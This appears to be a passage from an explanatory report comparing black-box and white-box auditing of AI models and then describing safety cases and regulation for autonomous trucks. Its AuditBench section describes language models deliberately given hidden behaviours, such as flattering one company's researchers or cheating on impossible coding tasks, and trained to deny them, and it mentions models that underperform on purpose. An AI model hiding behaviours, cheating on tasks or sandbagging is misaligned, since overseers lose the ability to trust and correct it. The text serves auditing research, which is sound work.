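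The difficulty seems to lie in the calculation. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model calculating part of a tiny network in one step plateaued at about 45% accuracy, which it could have reached by ignoring that part's weights. When the researchers split the work into several steps and left some of the arithmetic to ordinary code, accuracy rose to 99%.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) compares giving a language model a network's weights with only letting it query the network. Without tools, the model could read only networks with around 1,000 weights, and its answers varied between attempts. With a calculator, it accurately described and audited networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it could only send inputs to the network and see the predictions.

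*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) repeated the test on models trained on real patient data. Eight models predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. Liu and Yang made 24 flawed copies of them, for example by making a model underestimate the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only its predictions, without being told that some had planted flaws.

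GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A simple program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, but 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model.

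Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws. Its description then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights helped it find planted flaws.

Outside access worked so well partly because the auditor could request predictions for a whole table of imaginary patients in a single step. Simulating a cut-in can take minutes, so someone testing the truck can run far fewer tests, and information from inside the system could be more useful.

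### The case for inside access

Developers of language models decide how much access outside auditors get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Auditors with access to a model's internals can use gradients to find prompts that cause failures, and can study activations, the outputs of the model's units as it runs. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether this brings out a harmful ability that does not normally appear.

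Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documents and the developer's own test results, which help them decide what to test. They want every audit to state what access the auditors had, since finding no problem means less if the auditors could only send prompts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. A black-box audit examines the actual system rather than a description of it, works for any design, is easy to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of sharing the weights. However, a system may behave differently during testing. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Researchers still need to measure how much more auditors find when they can inspect a system's internals.

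### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to measure this. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

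An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
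| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of those three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the next message as if it were the user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for these tools. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more truthful, but it often made models admit to faults they did not have.

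Some white-box tools helped, but their effect depended on how the models had been trained. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on models given the stronger training.

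Individual cases show why the averages are hard to interpret. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. Inside access therefore helped, but text completion and prefilling, each with a helper, succeeded in 15 attempts. For the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, while user sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

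The helper made more difference to success than access did. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, an agent without a helper never used it. Adding the helper raised success by about 23 percentage points without giving the agent any new access. Agents also failed to use good evidence from inside the model. In a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

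These results come from one base model, a fairly weak investigator and behaviours that researchers planted, so they do not show that black-box access is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Are the test models realistic?

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models reliably showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might not have been at fault. The paper's method relies on fine-tuning, which requires access to the weights, and it worked on all seven. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning is useful, but it does not show that a black-box method would have failed.

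Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that change how well the tools work on it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied the logit lens, a white-box tool that shows which words a model is closest to predicting partway through its calculation. Across 19 test models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damaged test models could therefore make the logit lens look worse than it is. Test models could also make it look better than it is, because training for one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in the activations.

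In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary language models, rather than planting it, and changed the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

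They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. It saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the results were similar when two other companies' models made the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant words and the behaviour. But when the words did cause the behaviour, the output of one tool, which describes activations in plain language, stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

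The test excluded tools that alter activations, so it covers only part of what white-box access allows. Still, an auditor who can send prompts can test a change instead of predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues' program tried between five and fifteen changes for each behaviour, at a total cost of one or two dollars.

White-box tools are also improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) modified a tool that describes activations in plain language. They let it use information from several layers and positions and reduced its false claims, which improved its scores on auditing tasks, but training it for longer made some of those scores worse. A poor result for one version is therefore weak evidence about what auditors could learn from the same activations.

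### Access or tools

Most of these differences come from the tools rather than the level of access. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the best and worst techniques for professionals used the same code. Gradients and neuron coverage come from the same network, and AuditBench's text completion tool went from useless to best without extra access. When Liu and Yang kept the auditor the same and added only the weights, the description barely improved.

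Some results still require access to the system's internals, whatever tool is used. A verifier that works from the weights can prove that a network has a property for every input in a range, which a black-box tester usually can't do. Access also makes faults easier to repair. Basili and Selby's code readers knew which line was wrong as soon as they found a fault, while the testers still had to search for the line. A truck maker could sensibly use a black-box search to find the cut-ins that cause crashes, then use its access to the software to find out why.

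## How safety cases and regulators combine the evidence

A truck's maker can inspect the software, search it for failures and simulate it, but regulators, haulage firms and other drivers have to decide whether to rely on the results. Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. People can trust an unsafe system, as when a safety driver looks at a phone while the software fails to detect a pedestrian. They can also distrust a fairly safe one, as when someone refuses to ride in a Waymo car for fear of injury, although Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

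Validation makes a system more trustworthy only if engineers fix the problems it finds, and people will trust the system more only if they believe the results. In a report to Congress, NHTSA gives its administrator's view that automated vehicles will deliver their benefits only if the public trusts them, and that this trust must rest on demonstrable safety.

### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose the truck's maker reports 300 simulated cut-ins without a crash. If the maker drew the cut-ins at random, this result rules out a crash rate above about 1% in the simulator. The result is much weaker evidence if engineers adjusted the truck until it passed those same 300 tests, discarded 40 crashes as simulator errors, or updated the software afterwards.

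An outsider needs to know how the maker chose the tests, which software version it tested and what happened in every run, including discarded ones. The maker should also show how well the simulator matches real road conditions, and let someone else repeat some of the tests.

### A safety case for cut-ins

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Suppose the maker claims that, on motorways free of ice, the truck causes a crash in fewer than two in a million cut-ins. With invented figures, the argument might have four steps:

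| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The engineers know which crashes a cut-in can cause. | A hazard list names two: the truck hits the car, or brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits the truck. |
| The braking rule prevents the first kind if the truck knows the car's position and speed, the gap is large enough and the car holds its speed. | A proof, which assumes the truck can slow by 5 metres per second every second. |
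| With sensor errors, small gaps and cars that brake, the truck causes one crash in a million cut-ins. | A simulated failure rate that counts both kinds of crash. |
| Real cut-ins, sensor errors and brakes resemble the simulated ones. | Recordings of 50,000 cut-ins, and brake measurements. |

None of these items could support the claim alone. The road data would have to include 1.5 million cut-ins without a crash, thirty times as many as the maker recorded. The proof covers only ideal conditions, but it lets the engineers focus their simulations on the others.

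Suppose new recordings show that very short gaps are three times as common as the simulation assumed. If all the simulated crashes involved such gaps, the estimate rises to three in a million and the claim fails. The hazard list and the proof are still valid. The maker can improve the truck, or limit the claim to roads where drivers leave more room.

A wrong braking figure is more serious because the proof and the simulation both use it. If a fully loaded truck slows by only 4 metres per second every second, as in the earlier track test, both pieces of evidence fail, even though they appeared to be separate. Assessors should look for assumptions that several steps share.

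An incomplete hazard list is the hardest failure to notice. If nobody had listed the vehicle behind the truck, the proof would still be valid and the simulated rate might be correct for the crashes it included. The gap might not be noticed until vehicles started hitting the truck from behind. One precaution is to have a second team write its own list without seeing the first, because the hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues compared produced very different lists.

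### The UN rules

The United Nations has made the safety case central to its rules for automated driving. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle standards forum approved two closely related texts. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide for themselves whether to make it law.

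Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a shorter wait of about a month.

Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Makers must have an audited safety management system (their procedures for finding and controlling risks) and submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News adds that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. After release, makers must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year, according to Sandhu and colleagues.

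The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This allows for different designs but leaves more to each assessor's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom has already listed requirements with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions with no matching requirement. A guidance document should help, but it will not be adopted before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

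### Europe, UL 4600 and the United States

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. A driverless truck that shuttles between two depots could therefore qualify. The regulation combines tests with documents showing that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service.

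The European definition is probably easier to meet than the UN's, because ordinary drivers are not always careful. Waymo's injury figures compare its cars with ordinary drivers, so they fit the European definition better than the UN one.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires an independently assessed safety case but does not prescribe particular tests. The developer has to justify its own mix of evidence and choose measurements to take during use that would show if a claim was wrong.

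The United States has no federal approval step for automated driving, and in May 2026 it had no federal safety rule specifically for it, as Inside Global Tech notes. Makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting a global regulation once the forum approves it, or explain in writing why they cannot.

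So far NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, on 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management and testing, with a deadline a year later. The US Department of Transportation's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposes independent assessments, but only for companies that volunteer. NHTSA is also removing obstacles to new designs. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the agency proposed in June to stop requiring hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that only software can drive.

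| | UN No. 185 and No. 26 | EU 2022/1426 | UL 4600 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | No. 185 awaiting entry into force; No. 26 a template | In force | Voluntary | No approval step |
| Audit | Safety management system and safety case | Safety management system and safety concept | Independent assessment of the safety case | None required |
| Simulation | Required, with credible tools | Authority assesses the maker's results and tools | Developer chooses and justifies | None required |
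| Track and road tests | Both required | Authority runs its own tests | Developer chooses and justifies | None required |
| Monitoring in use | Data recorder, event reports, annual data | Maker reports data to the authority | Measurements that check the safety case | Incident reports |

### Warning signs before a crash

Regulators would rather learn about a problem from near misses than from crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible warning signs, using recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The signs included the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, which is that distance divided by the closing speed. If a car is 7 metres ahead and moving 5 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 1.4 seconds.

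Distance scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. These measures would help with cut-ins, but they would have missed Waymo's cars driving past school buses, because a car can do that with plenty of room on all sides.

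### Why assessors test from outside

Black-box tests suit outside assessors of autonomous trucks for much the same reasons they suit auditors of language models. The assessor does not need the source code, so the manufacturer can keep its trade secrets.

Utesch, Brandies and colleagues, in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, argue that authorities need behaviour-based tests because a neural network's source code shows how it learns but not how it will drive. They compare the problem to examining a human driver, whose brain the examiner can't inspect either. In their version of the theory test, the software runs in a car while a person drives, and assessors compare its decisions with the driver's. In the practical test, the software drives in traffic with a supervisor ready to intervene.

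The comparison with a driving test has limits. Utesch and colleagues note that a learner driver has 16 to 21 years of experience of the world and can apply a few lessons to many situations. A network that handles ten cut-ins well may fail at an eleventh that looks similar to a person. The software's own errors also never build up in the theory test, just as they don't in tests on stored pictures.

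An authority can run only a small number of tests itself. Fifty track tests without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 6%. Such tests are more useful for checking the maker's evidence. Suppose the maker submits results for 10,000 cut-ins and the assessor repeats 30, chosen at random. If a tenth of the maker's results were wrong, the chance of picking 30 correct ones would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The assessor has to choose the cases, because a maker that knows them in advance can prepare the truck for them.

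### Why the rules still ask for documents

The European Commission requires makers to describe the truck's sensors, the connections between its components, the outline of its software architecture and its response to faults. They must also explain how they selected normal, critical and failure scenarios. The Commission requires documents as well as tests because, according to its regulation, these systems are complex.

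With these documents, an assessor can choose more revealing tests. If the diagram shows that the radar and camera share a power supply, the assessor can cut that supply and see whether the truck stops safely. A tester who knew nothing about the design might switch off each sensor separately and miss the problem. The documents also provide evidence about failures too rare to appear in a few dozen tests, and about how the maker will handle later changes. An assessment under these rules is therefore grey-box, although some of its tests are black-box.

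End-to-end systems make this harder, because a diagram of a single large network explains little. In October 2026, Japan told the UN group that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions, are hard to test reproducibly, and make the cause of an accident difficult to find. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering whether to amend the rules.

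The same site reports a British discussion about approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that uses it. A supplier could then go through one audit instead of one for every vehicle type. But the supplier might withhold information that the vehicle's maker needs, and the law would have to specify who is responsible when the system and vehicle fail together.

### Approval in stages

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, object to deciding once, late in development, whether a system passes. They propose approving specific combinations of use and context, and revising the list as evidence arrives. For the truck, "carrying freight on dry motorways by day" might come first, and rain or darkness later. They describe three stages:

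1. In early-phase testing, developers check the parts and build models of the system and its surroundings.
2. In transitional testing, they deliberately put the system into difficult situations, in detailed simulations or under close control in the real world.
3. In confirmatory testing, the system works within its approved limits while people monitor it, and the monitoring decreases as they learn how it behaves.

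A failure can send the system back to an earlier stage. Developers can also change the design or the requirements at any stage.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its radio connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. The model leaves the chance of losing the connection as an unknown, *p*. Suppose the drone passes ten crossings, and the robot is at each one 2% of the time. The chance of landing on the robot is then about 10 × *p* × 0.02, or 0.2*p*. If the regulator accepts one such landing in 1,000 flights, *p* must not exceed 0.005 at each crossing. Tests might then find a *p* of 0.001 in the suburbs and 0.01 in the city centre, where buildings block the signal. The regulator could approve suburban flights and refuse the others. (The numbers are invented.)

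Bakirtzis and colleagues compare approving autonomous systems in stages to the way the US Food and Drug Administration first allows a drug for limited uses under careful supervision, then widens its approval as studies confirm that the drug is safe and effective. They accept that the procedure cannot be copied directly, but offer it as proof that approval in stages is possible.

Truck testing differs from drug trials in two important ways. Unlike patients in a drug trial, drivers near a test truck have not agreed to take part. A truck's software may also change every few weeks, whereas a drug keeps the same composition from one stage to the next.

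Stages do not solve the problem of rare failures either. If the truck completes 100,000 cut-ins on dry roads without a crash, this rules out only crash rates above about 30 in a million, but the rate claimed in the safety case above was below two in a million. The regulator would still need simulation and proofs before widening the approval. If the requirements can be revised, a developer whose truck fails could also ask for an easier requirement instead of fixing the truck. A public record of every change and the reason for it would make this harder to hide.

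Limiting a system to the contexts where good evidence supports it is sensible, and regulators already do this in part. California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered closed lanes. The European Commission limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year, then decided to lift the limit for automated parking first. That change took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

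### Approving software updates

An approval applies to a particular version of the software. Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN rules assume vehicles will not change their behaviour by learning while driving. Under that assumption, the version an assessor examined stays the same until the maker releases another. The EU regulation requires an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. Under the UN's separate regulation on software updates, the maker changes this number when an update requires a new or extended approval. Minor updates do not need either kind of approval.

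Much depends on whether the maker recognises that an update matters. One update made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, but an engineer who looked only at the update's purpose might not have seen any reason to test again whether the cars stopped for them.

Fully re-approving every release would delay urgent repairs, though it would be safer in principle. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed instead to audit how companies manage their AI, including training data, testing, control of changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one aim is to avoid re-approving each model update.

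Auditing a company's procedures would suit frequent updates, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad version. Regulators could reduce this risk by combining the audit with a fixed set of black-box regression tests, plus some that the maker has not seen, and by limiting each release to a small part of the fleet at first. The assessor could run the tests automatically on every version without the source code, and would ask for a new safety case only when a test result or the maker's own analysis showed that an earlier claim no longer held.
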